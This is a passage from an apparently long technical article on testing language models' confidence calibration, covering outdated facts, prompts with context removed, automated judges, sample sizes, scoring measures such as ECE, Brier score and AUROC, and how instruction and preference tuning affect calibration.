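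The tester should therefore compare facts of the same kind and similar prominence. Ammar Khodja and colleagues estimated prominence from monthly visits to Wikipedia articles and found that models are more likely to know facts about popular subjects. When a question asks who holds a job now, it also helps to ask the model who held it a year or two before the cutoff. If the model doesn't know, its error about the present is only weak evidence of stale knowledge.

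A stricter method is to give the same question to two models, one trained before the fact changed and one trained after. Elbadry and colleagues did this with 618 questions for Llama-2 and Mistral-7B. The question's wording and subject can't explain a difference between the models' results, but differences other than their training cutoffs could.

### Questions with the context removed

The best way to test for missing context is to compare two versions of the same question. Suppose an employee asks how many days of leave they can carry into next year. In one version, the prompt includes the company's leave policy. In the other, the tester has removed the sentence that gives the limit. The question is equally difficult in both, but only the first prompt contains the answer, so a well-calibrated model should be confident in the first version and much less confident in the second.

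Zhu and colleagues used a similar method to test the effect of a misleading passage. They asked the same questions about past office-holders with and without a passage about the current one. For example, a question might be who was president of the United States in July 2007, with a passage describing Donald Trump's election in November 2024. Microsoft's Phi-4 answered 48% of the questions correctly without the passage and 10% with it. It gave the current office-holder's name 7% of the time without the passage and 78% with it. Since the questions were the same, the passage must have caused the drop in accuracy.

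Removing a passage doesn't make a question unanswerable if the model already knows the answer from training. Using invented companies and people avoids this. The remaining text may also imply the answer, so a person should read every shortened version. If all the incomplete prompts are shorter than the complete ones, a system may learn to recognise them by length. Replacing the deleted passage with an irrelevant one of similar length solves that problem.

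The complete versions also show whether the model abstains too readily. Suppose it declines to answer 75 of 100 incomplete questions. If it also declines 20 of the same questions when the policy is complete, some of its success on the incomplete versions comes from a general reluctance to answer. A model that declined every question would score perfectly on the incomplete ones but be useless. AbstentionBench, the benchmark that includes the question about the dog's medicine, also has answerable questions for this reason.

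A few controls should leave out a detail that doesn't affect the answer, such as the employee's department when the policy allows everyone to carry over five days.

The same pairs can test outdated documents if the tester adds a third version with last year's policy. For public facts, Wikipedia's revision history provides real old texts with exact dates. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o write their passages, which is easier but may produce text more direct than a real document. The tester can remove the sentence partway through a task to test what happens when an agent's working history is shortened.

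### Keeping newer information out

A model can receive newer information without the tester noticing. Paleka and colleagues cite a reported system prompt for Anthropic's Claude app stating that Donald Trump had taken office on 20 January 2025, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024. A tester who asked the app for the current president would get the right answer and might conclude that the model's training data ended later than it did.

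It is safer to use the model through an API, with search turned off and the tester's own system prompt. Recording the exact model version also matters, because a service may switch to a newer model under the same name.

A fixed collection of saved documents is more reliable than a date-restricted web search for recreating the information available at a past date. Paleka and colleagues limited a search to January through September 2024 and got a page dated 14 January that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October. Even when the pages really are old, today's search engine may favour those that later became important. A search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic.

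### Checking the automatic judge

Matching names is enough to grade answers about coaches, but longer answers usually need a judge, often another language model, to compare each response with the reference answer. Pęzik and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and compared its scores with those of two people on 500 questions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. The results were 0.81 and 0.83, which is good agreement, but the judge may still make some errors.

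Pęzik and colleagues warn that the judge could give a high score to a plausible but outdated answer. For example, the boxer George Foreman died in March 2025, but a model asked for the date of his death might reply that he was still alive as of 2025. Of one model's 252 answers about events after the cutoff, 20 got full marks, through either lucky guesses or mistakes by the judge.

A little algebra shows how much such mistakes matter. Let a be the model's true accuracy, s the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts by mistake. Then:

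measured accuracy = a × s + (1 − a) × f

Suppose the judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. A model with a true accuracy of 45% will have a measured accuracy of about 48%, which is close enough for many purposes. But if the model is right about only 5% of changed facts, its measured accuracy on them will be about 14%, nearly three times the true figure. The judge's errors therefore hide the most overconfidence on the kinds of facts the model most often gets wrong.

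If the tester knows s and f, rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true accuracy:

a = (measured accuracy − f) / (s − f)

A measured accuracy of 14.25% therefore corrects to (0.1425 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 5%. The correction fails if the judge makes more mistakes on some groups than on others, and the Foreman example suggests it might do so on changed facts. People should therefore label a random sample from each group, including abstentions and the incomplete questions. Kappa alone isn't enough for the correction because it doesn't show whether the judge is too generous or too strict.

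### How many questions to ask

For a measured accuracy p on n independent questions, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. If a model answers 45% of 100 questions correctly, the margin is about 10 percentage points, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 55%. With 400 questions the margin is about 5 points, and with 1,600 it is about 2.4.

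This formula works poorly when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%, which is common with changed facts. If a model gets none of 100 questions right, the formula gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives a range from 0% to about 4%. Ammar Khodja and colleagues used the Wilson interval when they checked 50 of their questions by hand and found one faulty. Recalculating it puts the share of sound questions between about 90% and 99.6%, slightly narrower than the 85% to 99% that they report.

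How many questions a test set needs depends on the smallest group of answers the tester wants to describe. If 400 answers are spread evenly over ten levels of confidence, each level has 40 answers and a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Elbadry's team asked Qwen2.5-7B all 3,511 questions, but only 37 of its answers named a past holder of the post. That is too few to estimate precisely how confident the model is when it gives an outdated answer.

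Several questions about one fact also provide less evidence than the same number about different facts. A model that doesn't know a club's coach in 2024 probably won't know the coach in 2025 either. The 3,511 questions concern 1,342 facts, so for some purposes 1,342 is the better measure of the test set's size. If the tester also trains a classifier on the data, all the questions about one fact should be kept together in either the training set or the test set, so that the classifier can't succeed by memorising the club.

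The rate of change determines how many facts to collect. With the two-year average tenure from the earlier example, about 53% of clubs will have changed coach 18 months after the cutoff. A tester who wants 400 changed facts would therefore need about 760 clubs, or about 1,500 if the model knew the original coach at only half of them.

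## Obtaining and scoring confidence estimates

Once the test questions are ready, the tester needs a confidence estimate for each of the model's answers. The five common ways to get one differ in how much computation and access to the model they require, and they can give very different numbers for the same answer.

### The probability of the answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a multiple-choice question, the tester can end the prompt with "Answer:" and read the probabilities of the letters A to D. The most likely letter is the model's answer, and its probability is the confidence estimate.

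The four probabilities rarely add up to 1, because the model also gives some probability to other words. The tester therefore divides by their total:

confidence in A = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B) + P(C) + P(D))

If A has a probability of 0.60 and the other three letters share 0.20, the confidence in A is 0.60 / 0.80, or 0.75.

Using token probabilities takes almost no extra computation, since the model calculates them anyway, but the company running the model has to reveal them. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models but could analyse token probabilities for only three. DeepSeek's service and OpenAI's o3 supplied no usable probabilities, and GPT-4o's service showed only the five most likely tokens.

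A model's phrasing can also distort the measurement. Chat models often begin with "Certainly" or "Sure", and Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, point out that these models' first-token probabilities match their accuracy poorly. If the model reasons first and writes "the answer should be C", it will almost certainly answer C next, even if the reasoning was bad.

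For an answer in free text, the tester can estimate confidence by multiplying the probabilities of all its tokens. But longer answers tend to get lower confidence, and different wordings of the same answer split the probability. A model might give 0.5 to "Luis Enrique" and 0.4 to "The coach is Luis Enrique", so each wording scores lower than the 0.9 total for the name.

### The probability of "true"

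Another method, called P(True), is to show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and read the probability of the token "true". It works for answers of any length because the model judges the whole answer. It takes a second request for each answer and still requires access to token probabilities. The result depends on whether the prompt presents the answer as the model's own or as the user's.

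### Asking for a number

Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model states when asked. This method works with any model that can follow the instruction and adds only a few words to the reply.

In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a typical prompt. They asked the model for a whole number from 0 to 100 and told it that 100 means complete certainty, 50 a coin flip, and 25 a random guess among four options. Other researchers let the model choose a phrase, which they then convert to a number. Sanz-Guerrero's team used seven phrases with evenly spaced values, from "very low" at 0 to "very high" at 1, with "somewhat high" at 0.67.

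Models tend to give round numbers, as people do. In Michael and colleagues' study, 91% of the confidence ratings from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61% from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' study, nearly all the ratings from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were either near 25 or between 80 and 100. If most answers share a few ratings, a program can't do much to separate good answers from bad ones by confidence.

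The measured overconfidence also depends on what models are asked to rate. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) had 12 models rate both their confidence and their ability to do a task. On its standard tasks, the confidence ratings exceeded accuracy by an average of 20 percentage points, and the ability ratings by 14.

### Agreement among several answers

A tester can also ask the same question ten times, with the service set to allow some randomness, and use the share of answers that agree as the confidence. This doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, but it costs ten times as much as asking once.

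Semantic entropy is a more refined version that measures how much the answers differ in meaning. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, credit the idea of measuring uncertainty over meanings to Kuhn and colleagues in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues in 2024. A program first groups the answers that mean the same thing, for example by having another model check whether each implies the other. "Brown", "It's Brown" and "The head coach is Brown" would all go in one group. If p₁ is the share of answers in the first group, p₂ the share in the second, and so on, then:

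semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Adams coached the invented club from the previous section until 2019, Brown coached it until 2024, and Clark has coached it since. A tester asks a model ten times who coached the club in 2021. Eight answers mean Brown, which is correct, and two mean Adams. The entropy is −(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) = 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30 nats.

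Now the tester asks who coaches the club today. The model's training data end in 2022, so all ten answers are "Brown". All ten are wrong, but they form a single group with a share of 1. Since ln 1 is 0, the entropy is 0, the lowest possible value.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows only whether its answer is stable. A model that learned the name of a team's coach well will keep giving that name after the coach has left. Repetition should work better for detecting confabulated answers, because a model that invents a name may invent a different one each time.

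To convert an answer's entropy into a confidence, the tester needs a set of answers already marked right or wrong, to see how often those with similar entropy were right. An entropy of 0.50 nats doesn't mean 50% confidence, because entropy isn't a probability.

### Classifiers trained on internal activations

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A tester can record these for a few thousand questions with known answers, then train a small classifier on them to predict whether the model's answer is right. For a new question, the classifier's output serves as the confidence estimate.

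This requires access to the inside of the model, which companies don't usually give for their commercial models, and enough marked answers to train on. After that, each estimate costs very little. But the classifier may fail on questions unlike those it learned from. If every training question concerned a fact that hadn't changed, the classifier may have learned that a firmly remembered name is a right answer, and "Brown" would get a high confidence again. (Elbadry and colleagues trained their classifiers to detect changed facts, which is a different task from detecting wrong answers.)

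### Expected calibration error

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), the tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width. In each bin, the tester takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, ignoring its sign, and then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

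An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence differs from accuracy by ten percentage points on average. ECE doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, so testers often also report mean confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident model.

ECE depends on how the answers are binned. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 0.62, of which 54 are right, and 100 at 0.68, of which 76 are right. In a single bin from 0.6 to 0.7, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.65, so the ECE is 0. Splitting that bin at 0.65 gives a gap of 0.08 between confidence and accuracy in each half, so the ECE is 0.08.

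The choice of measure also affects real results. With ten bins, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found errors of 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. With a smoothed version that doesn't use bins, the errors were 0.059 and 0.115, so the difference between the two models more than tripled.

The method of obtaining confidence affects ECE even more. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared methods on MMLU, a set of exam-style multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The table shows the ECE for three of the chat models they tested.

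| Model | Probability of answer letter | Probability of "true" | Stated percentage | Stated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

Stated confidence had a very poor ECE of 0.68 here, but the test was unusual. It scored the model's confidence in all four options, three of which are always wrong, and an ECE that high is only possible if the model gave high percentages to many wrong options. In normal use, a model rates only the answer it chose. Michael and colleagues tested that case with GPT-4o and two Llama models, and found that stated confidence was usually slightly better calibrated than token probability. However, their models reasoned before answering, which tends to raise the token probability. Neither result shows which method is better in general, so it makes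 sense to try more than one on the questions of interest.

A low ECE also doesn't mean that the confidence estimates are useful. A model that is right 70% of the time can get a perfect ECE by assigning 0.7 confidence to every answer, but this doesn't help the user decide which answers to trust.

### Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

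Brier score = mean of (confidence − outcome)²

Lower is better. There are no bins, and a model does best on average by giving its honest estimate. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence c, the expected score is:

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right, (c − p)², is the penalty for stating the wrong confidence, and it is zero when c equals p. The second term, p(1 − p), is the uncertainty that remains even with the right confidence. In the earlier example of a coach 18 months after the cutoff, the appropriate confidence was 0.45. A model that states 0.45 has an expected score of about 0.25, and one that states 0.95 has an expected score of about 0.50.

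Brier scores from tests of different difficulty aren't comparable, because the score also reflects the uncertainty that remains when calibration is perfect. A model can be perfectly calibrated on two tests and still get a worse score on the harder one.

### AUROC and selective answering

AUROC measures whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. In this section the target is a wrong answer, not a changed fact. The tester pairs every correct answer with every wrong one and counts the pairs in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half:

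AUROC = (pairs with the correct answer higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Suppose a model gives three correct answers with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones with confidences of 0.7 and 0.5. Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all would leave it unchanged but worsen the calibration.

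A good order makes selective answering possible, in which a system answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold. The tester reports the share of questions the system answers and its accuracy on those. The model above gets 60% right if it answers all five questions. With a threshold of 0.55, it answers four and gets 75% right. With a threshold of 0.75, it answers two and gets both right.

A threshold can stop working as facts age, as it did for Zhang and Choi's T5 system.

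### A perfect score that hides stale answers

Suppose a model with a search tool answers 1,000 questions and states a confidence of 0.9 every time. Of the questions, 900 concern facts that are still current, and the model answers 95% of these correctly. The other 100 concern facts that changed after training. Its searches find the new information for some of these, so it answers 45% correctly.

| Group | Answers | Correct | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Brier score |
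|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current facts | 900 | 855 | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Changed facts | 100 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.45 | +0.45 | 0.45 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.09 |

All the answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.9, so the ECE is 0. But the model is overconfident by 45 percentage points on changed facts. The two groups' errors cancel out, as in the earlier example of the 100 office-holders. The changed facts contribute half of the total Brier score of 0.09, but the total alone doesn't show this.

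Now suppose the model states 0.95 for current facts and 0.45 for changed ones. The ECE is still 0. The Brier score becomes:

0.9 × (0.95 × 0.05) + 0.1 × (0.45 × 0.55) = 0.04275 + 0.02475 = 0.0675

AUROC also improves. When every answer had the same confidence, every pair of one correct and one wrong answer was a tie, so the AUROC was 0.5. The 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones make 90,000 pairs. In 855 × 55 = 47,025 of them, the correct answer is about a current fact and the wrong one is about a changed fact, so the correct one now has the higher confidence. Another 40,950 pairs are ties because both answers come from the same group, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is now (47,025 + 20,475) / 90,000, or 0.75.

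The model can now also answer selectively. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, it answers 900 questions and its accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, but it also withholds 45 correct answers about changed facts.

All of this improvement comes from telling the two groups apart. Within each group, every answer still has the same confidence, so the AUROC is still 0.5. A good overall AUROC therefore doesn't show that the model can pick out its wrong answers about changed facts.

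A real system would rarely know exactly which facts have changed, but even a rough signal helps. Suppose it can only flag 200 answers as involving facts that change often, and these include all 100 changed facts and 100 current ones. The flagged answers are right 70% of the time and the rest 95%. Using these accuracies as the confidence gives a Brier score of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.72. This achieves a little under half of the possible improvement in Brier score and most of the possible improvement in AUROC. The model would still be overconfident on the changed facts, but by 25 points instead of 45.

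### Reporting the groups separately

A pooled score can hide a large error in one group of answers, so testers should report calibration separately for answers based on outdated information, answers that lack necessary information, and answers based on current and complete information. Useful figures for each group are the number of answers, mean confidence, accuracy and the Brier score.

A frozen model will look overconfident on the stale group even if it assigns the appropriate confidence of 0.45 to each answer about a football coach. It is fairer to compare its confidence with the level justified by how often such facts change.

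Some measures also stop working when almost every answer in a group is wrong, which often happens with stale or missing information. AUROC compares correct answers with wrong ones, so it is undefined when no answer is correct. In that case, ECE equals the mean confidence.

The tester also has to decide how to count abstentions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat a refusal as a random guess with a confidence of 25%. Michael and colleagues dropped 54 replies in which the model said something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because their plan had no rule for scoring them. This did little harm in their test of ordinary questions, but in a test of missing information it would remove the replies in which the model did the right thing. Testers should therefore report the share of abstentions in each group alongside the calibration figures.

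### How well calibrated are current models?

The best recent models are fairly well calibrated on ordinary questions, but other models are not. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 new multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and things a model couldn't know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. A human volunteer answered the same questions, with internet access and one minute per question.

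The last column of the table, added for comparison, shows the Brier score each model would have got by always stating its average accuracy as its confidence. This score equals accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
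| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro got more answers right, while Claude's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better. The volunteer's confidence separated them better still. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence was no better than giving every answer the same confidence, and that of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a newer model, was much worse.

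The paper instead compares the models with a random guesser who always states 25% confidence, which gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse, but this is less damning than it sounds, because a guesser who is usually wrong and states low confidence can easily get a low Brier score. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the five, although it answered more than two-thirds of the questions correctly.

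The results for the unknowable questions are encouraging for cases of missing information. The better models mostly stated 25% confidence, which is right for a random guess among four options. If anything, they were underconfident, because they answered correctly far more than 25% of the time, which suggests that some of the wrong options were easy to rule out. But the prompt included the hint that 25 means a random guess, which a normal user wouldn't give.

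Multiple-choice tests may also make models look better calibrated than they are when users ask open questions. Users don't usually supply a list of possible answers when they ask, for example, who coaches a football club. *Mind the Confidence Gap* tested nine models on factual questions with and without a list containing the right answer and several wrong ones. Adding the list reduced the ECE by up to 90%.

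Some models are very poorly calibrated even on standard benchmarks. In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, Ghosh and Panday (2026) tested four models on four benchmarks. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 was right 23.3% of the time and had an ECE of 0.726. Because its accuracy was so low, most of that error must be overconfidence, and its mean confidence may have been as high as 96%.

Developers' own reports don't always include calibration figures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, measures factual errors with AA-Omniscience, a set of questions in 41 topics that the model must answer without searching. It counts correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Mythos 5.1 had a net score (the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones) of 0.57. It abstained less often than the earlier Mythos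 5, so it gave more correct answers and more wrong ones.

A net score, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, measures some aspects of selective answering but little about calibration. An answer with a probability p of being right adds p − (1 − p) to the score on average, which is positive whenever p is above 0.5. A model therefore does best by answering whenever it is more likely right than wrong, and its score doesn't depend on whether it can distinguish answers that are 60% likely to be right from those that are 99% likely. A net score of 0.57 could come from 60% correct and 3% wrong, or from 75% correct and 18% wrong, and a hospital and a quiz app might prefer different mixes.

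### Overconfidence on hard questions

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, a pattern they call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues looked for it in 11 language models from 2024 and 2025, none of which is among today's strongest. They registered their main analyses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out only the striking results. Across six sets of questions, the models' average confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%.

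Results differ widely between tests, which the average doesn't show. The table compares logic puzzles from the LSAT, an American law school admission test, with reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test.

| Model | Logic: confidence | Logic: accuracy | Reading: confidence | Reading: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 36% | 79% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71% | 45% | 83% | 99% |
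| o3 | 82% | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% | 97% | 93% | 99% |

GPT-4o was more confident on the puzzles, where it got about a third right, than on the reading questions, where it got nearly all right. The puzzles were easy for o3, which was underconfident on both tests. Only 86 puzzles remained after the researchers removed unusable replies, so the puzzle accuracies have margins of error of up to about ten points.

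A weakness of comparisons like this is that the tests differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. To isolate difficulty, the researchers built a test, LifeEval. Each question gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses how old the person will be at death, then states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age.

The researchers calculate the true probability from official American life tables. For each age in the range, they multiply the chance that the person lives to that age by the chance of dying at it, then add up the results. So the questions are all alike, and their difficulty doesn't depend on how the models perform.

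When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence moved in the right direction from the hardest to the easiest questions, but it rose by only 46 points, while the true probability rose by 82.

If a model's confidence follows its accuracy only loosely, it will be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which is known as the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may add to the overconfidence if people prefer confident answers.

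The models differed much more in their confidence than in the quality of their guesses. Claude Haiku 3's guesses had a 53% chance of being within range, close to the best possible average of 57%, but its mean confidence was 80%. It was nearly as confident on hard questions as on easy ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's guesses were about as good, and its mean confidence was 53%, almost exactly right. Across the whole test, the ECE averaged 0.04 for the five reasoning models and 0.15 for the other six.

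Some of the reasoning models' advantage may come from memory. An automated judge found clear signs of specific life-table figures in about 71% of the responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The hard-easy effect remained when the researchers kept only responses without such signs, but that left fewer than 50 questions for each of these two models.

In *Beyond Confidence*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across 12 models was 20 points on standard tasks and 42 on hard ones. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* examined three older models and found that their confidence was less sensitive to difficulty than people's.

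In LifeEval, the prompt states whether the guess must be within one year or within 20, yet the models adjusted their confidence too little. This is a bad sign for questions about changed facts, which are very hard for a frozen model but don't look hard. A model has a better chance of adjusting when a question is missing a detail than when a fact has changed, because it can notice the gap in the prompt.

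## How fine-tuning and prompting change confidence

A base model's token probabilities are usually fairly well calibrated on ordinary text. Instruction tuning tends to improve accuracy but make the probabilities too extreme, and further training on a particular task can make this worse. Prompting doesn't change the weights, but it can also raise confidence more than accuracy.

### Why base models tend to be calibrated

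In pretraining, the model's penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose 80% of the training texts that begin "The club's coach is" continue with "Brown" and 20% with "Adams". If the model gives Brown a probability of 0.95 and Adams 0.05, its average penalty is:

−(0.8 × ln 0.95 + 0.2 × ln 0.05) = 0.64

If the model gives Brown 0.8 and Adams 0.2, the penalty falls to 0.50, its lowest possible value. Training therefore pushes the probability of "Brown" down from 0.95 towards 0.8, and would push it up if it started at 0.6. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains that minimising this penalty makes the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data.

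*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes the related argument that a long pretraining run should remove overconfidence that a simple correction could fix. The correction multiplies all of a model's larger probabilities by the same factor, then rescales everything to add up to 1. If this reduces the average penalty, the model hasn't reached a minimum, because a large network could easily learn the correction. The paper also reprints OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards preferred or correct answers.

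These arguments are about calibration on individual tokens, but users care about whole answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts that a base model will also be calibrated over the meanings of its answers, provided it can predict from the question alone how often it would give each answer. The theory does not predict this for models trained with reinforcement learning, though it doesn't rule it out.

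Experiments on older models mostly gave similar results. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested eight sizes of Pythia, a family of open base models, in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. All eight had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.1 when predicting the next token of ordinary text, and larger models were better calibrated at completing names in Wikipedia passages. On exam questions, all eight did little better than guessing, but the larger ones were less confident and so had a lower ECE.

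None of this protects against outdated knowledge. The theory covers only questions that resemble the training data, and a question asked in 2026 doesn't resemble text that ends in 2022. A base model can match the frequencies in its data perfectly and still be badly overconfident about who coaches the club today. A claim can also be common in the data without being true, especially if many of the texts are old copies of web pages.

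### What instruction tuning does

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU exam questions to find out what makes chat models less well calibrated. They tested the instruction-tuned versions with and without the chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the model. The table shows the ECE of the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters.

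| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned, no template | Instruction-tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

On average, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1. Using the chat template raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE by another 2.7, so most of the increase in ECE came from instruction tuning.

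Results for individual models varied widely around the averages. Instruction tuning raised ECE by only 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B but by 32 for Gemma 3 4B. In all three families, the larger model's calibration worsened less, although three pairs are too few to establish a rule.

These figures cover all four options, so if the probabilities add up to 1, mean confidence is always 0.25, which is also the share of options that are correct. A high ECE here therefore means the probabilities are too extreme, with the favoured option too high and the others too low.

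The instruction-tuned models were also worse calibrated than their base versions when the researchers asked for confidence directly, whether as the probability of "true", a percentage or a phrase. The template's effect was less consistent. It lowered the ECE of three of the six models when the researchers measured confidence as the probability of "true".

The comparison makes some of the base models look better than they were. When confidence was measured by the probability of "true", the ECE of Gemma 3 4B rose from 0.02 in the base version to 0.65 in the instruction-tuned version with the template. But the base version was well calibrated because it hardly distinguished right options from wrong ones. Its Brier score was 0.188, almost exactly what it would have got by giving every option a confidence of 0.25.

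Base models were also poor at stating their confidence as a percentage, with ECEs between 0.17 and 0.52. Pretraining teaches a model to assign good probabilities to the next token, not to describe those probabilities in words.

### Judging its own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. They showed each model a question with a proposed answer, either in the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. On average, confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's own reply, by 16 percentage points when measured by the probability of "true", 18 when the model stated a percentage, and 27 when it used a phrase.

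This is the opposite of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. The researchers suggest that models implicitly treat the fact that they gave an answer as evidence that it is right. The wording of the prompts may also contribute, since one asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer".

The size of the effect varies a lot. When models stated their confidence as a percentage, it was 35 points for Qwen3 30B but less than 2 for Llama 3.1 70B. The effect also appeared on maths problems, questions about common misconceptions, and exam questions without answer options. The one commercial model in the study, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, was 8 to 22 points more confident in its own answers, depending on the method.

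As a remedy, the researchers propose a program that puts the model's answer in a user message with the question and asks the model whether the answer is correct. This requires one extra request and no training, and for some models it brings calibration back to about the level of the base version.

Framing answers as the user's rather than the model's own reduces overconfidence but doesn't eliminate it. A model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the total averaged between 198% and 315% for answers framed as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% for answers framed as the user's.

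Reframing probably wouldn't help much with changed facts, because it gives the model no new information. If confidence in "Brown" falls when the name appears in a user's message, it should fall just as much for a club that Brown still coaches. The lower confidence would improve average calibration, like the uniform reduction that Zhang and Choi tested, but it wouldn't help identify which answers are out of date.

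### What preference training adds

In preference training, the developer trains a separate reward model to predict which replies people prefer, then trains the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 that suggest how this could cause overconfidence. One found that reward models give higher scores to confident replies whether or not they are correct. The other found that preference training concentrates probability on the preferred answer, leaving less for alternatives that may be right.

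It is hard to say how much of the damage to calibration comes from preference training alone. Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, on instructions and then on preferences. Instruction tuning worsened calibration, but preference training caused no significant further harm. This is limited evidence about commercial models, because GPT-4 rather than people ranked the replies, and the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights while the original ones stay fixed.

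Fine-tuning on instruction examples that an OpenAI model had generated from 175 starting tasks harmed calibration more than fine-tuning on the same number written by volunteers, perhaps because the generated examples were more alike. Calibration got worse with each pass through the data when the researchers trained all the weights, but hardly changed when they used LoRA.

*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 by rephrasing questions. Combining answers to several phrasings hardly improved the base model's calibration, so one phrasing was enough for a good estimate. The chat version's answers depended more on the wording. Testing a chat model's confidence with only one prompt may therefore measure the effect of that prompt.

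### Training on familiar facts

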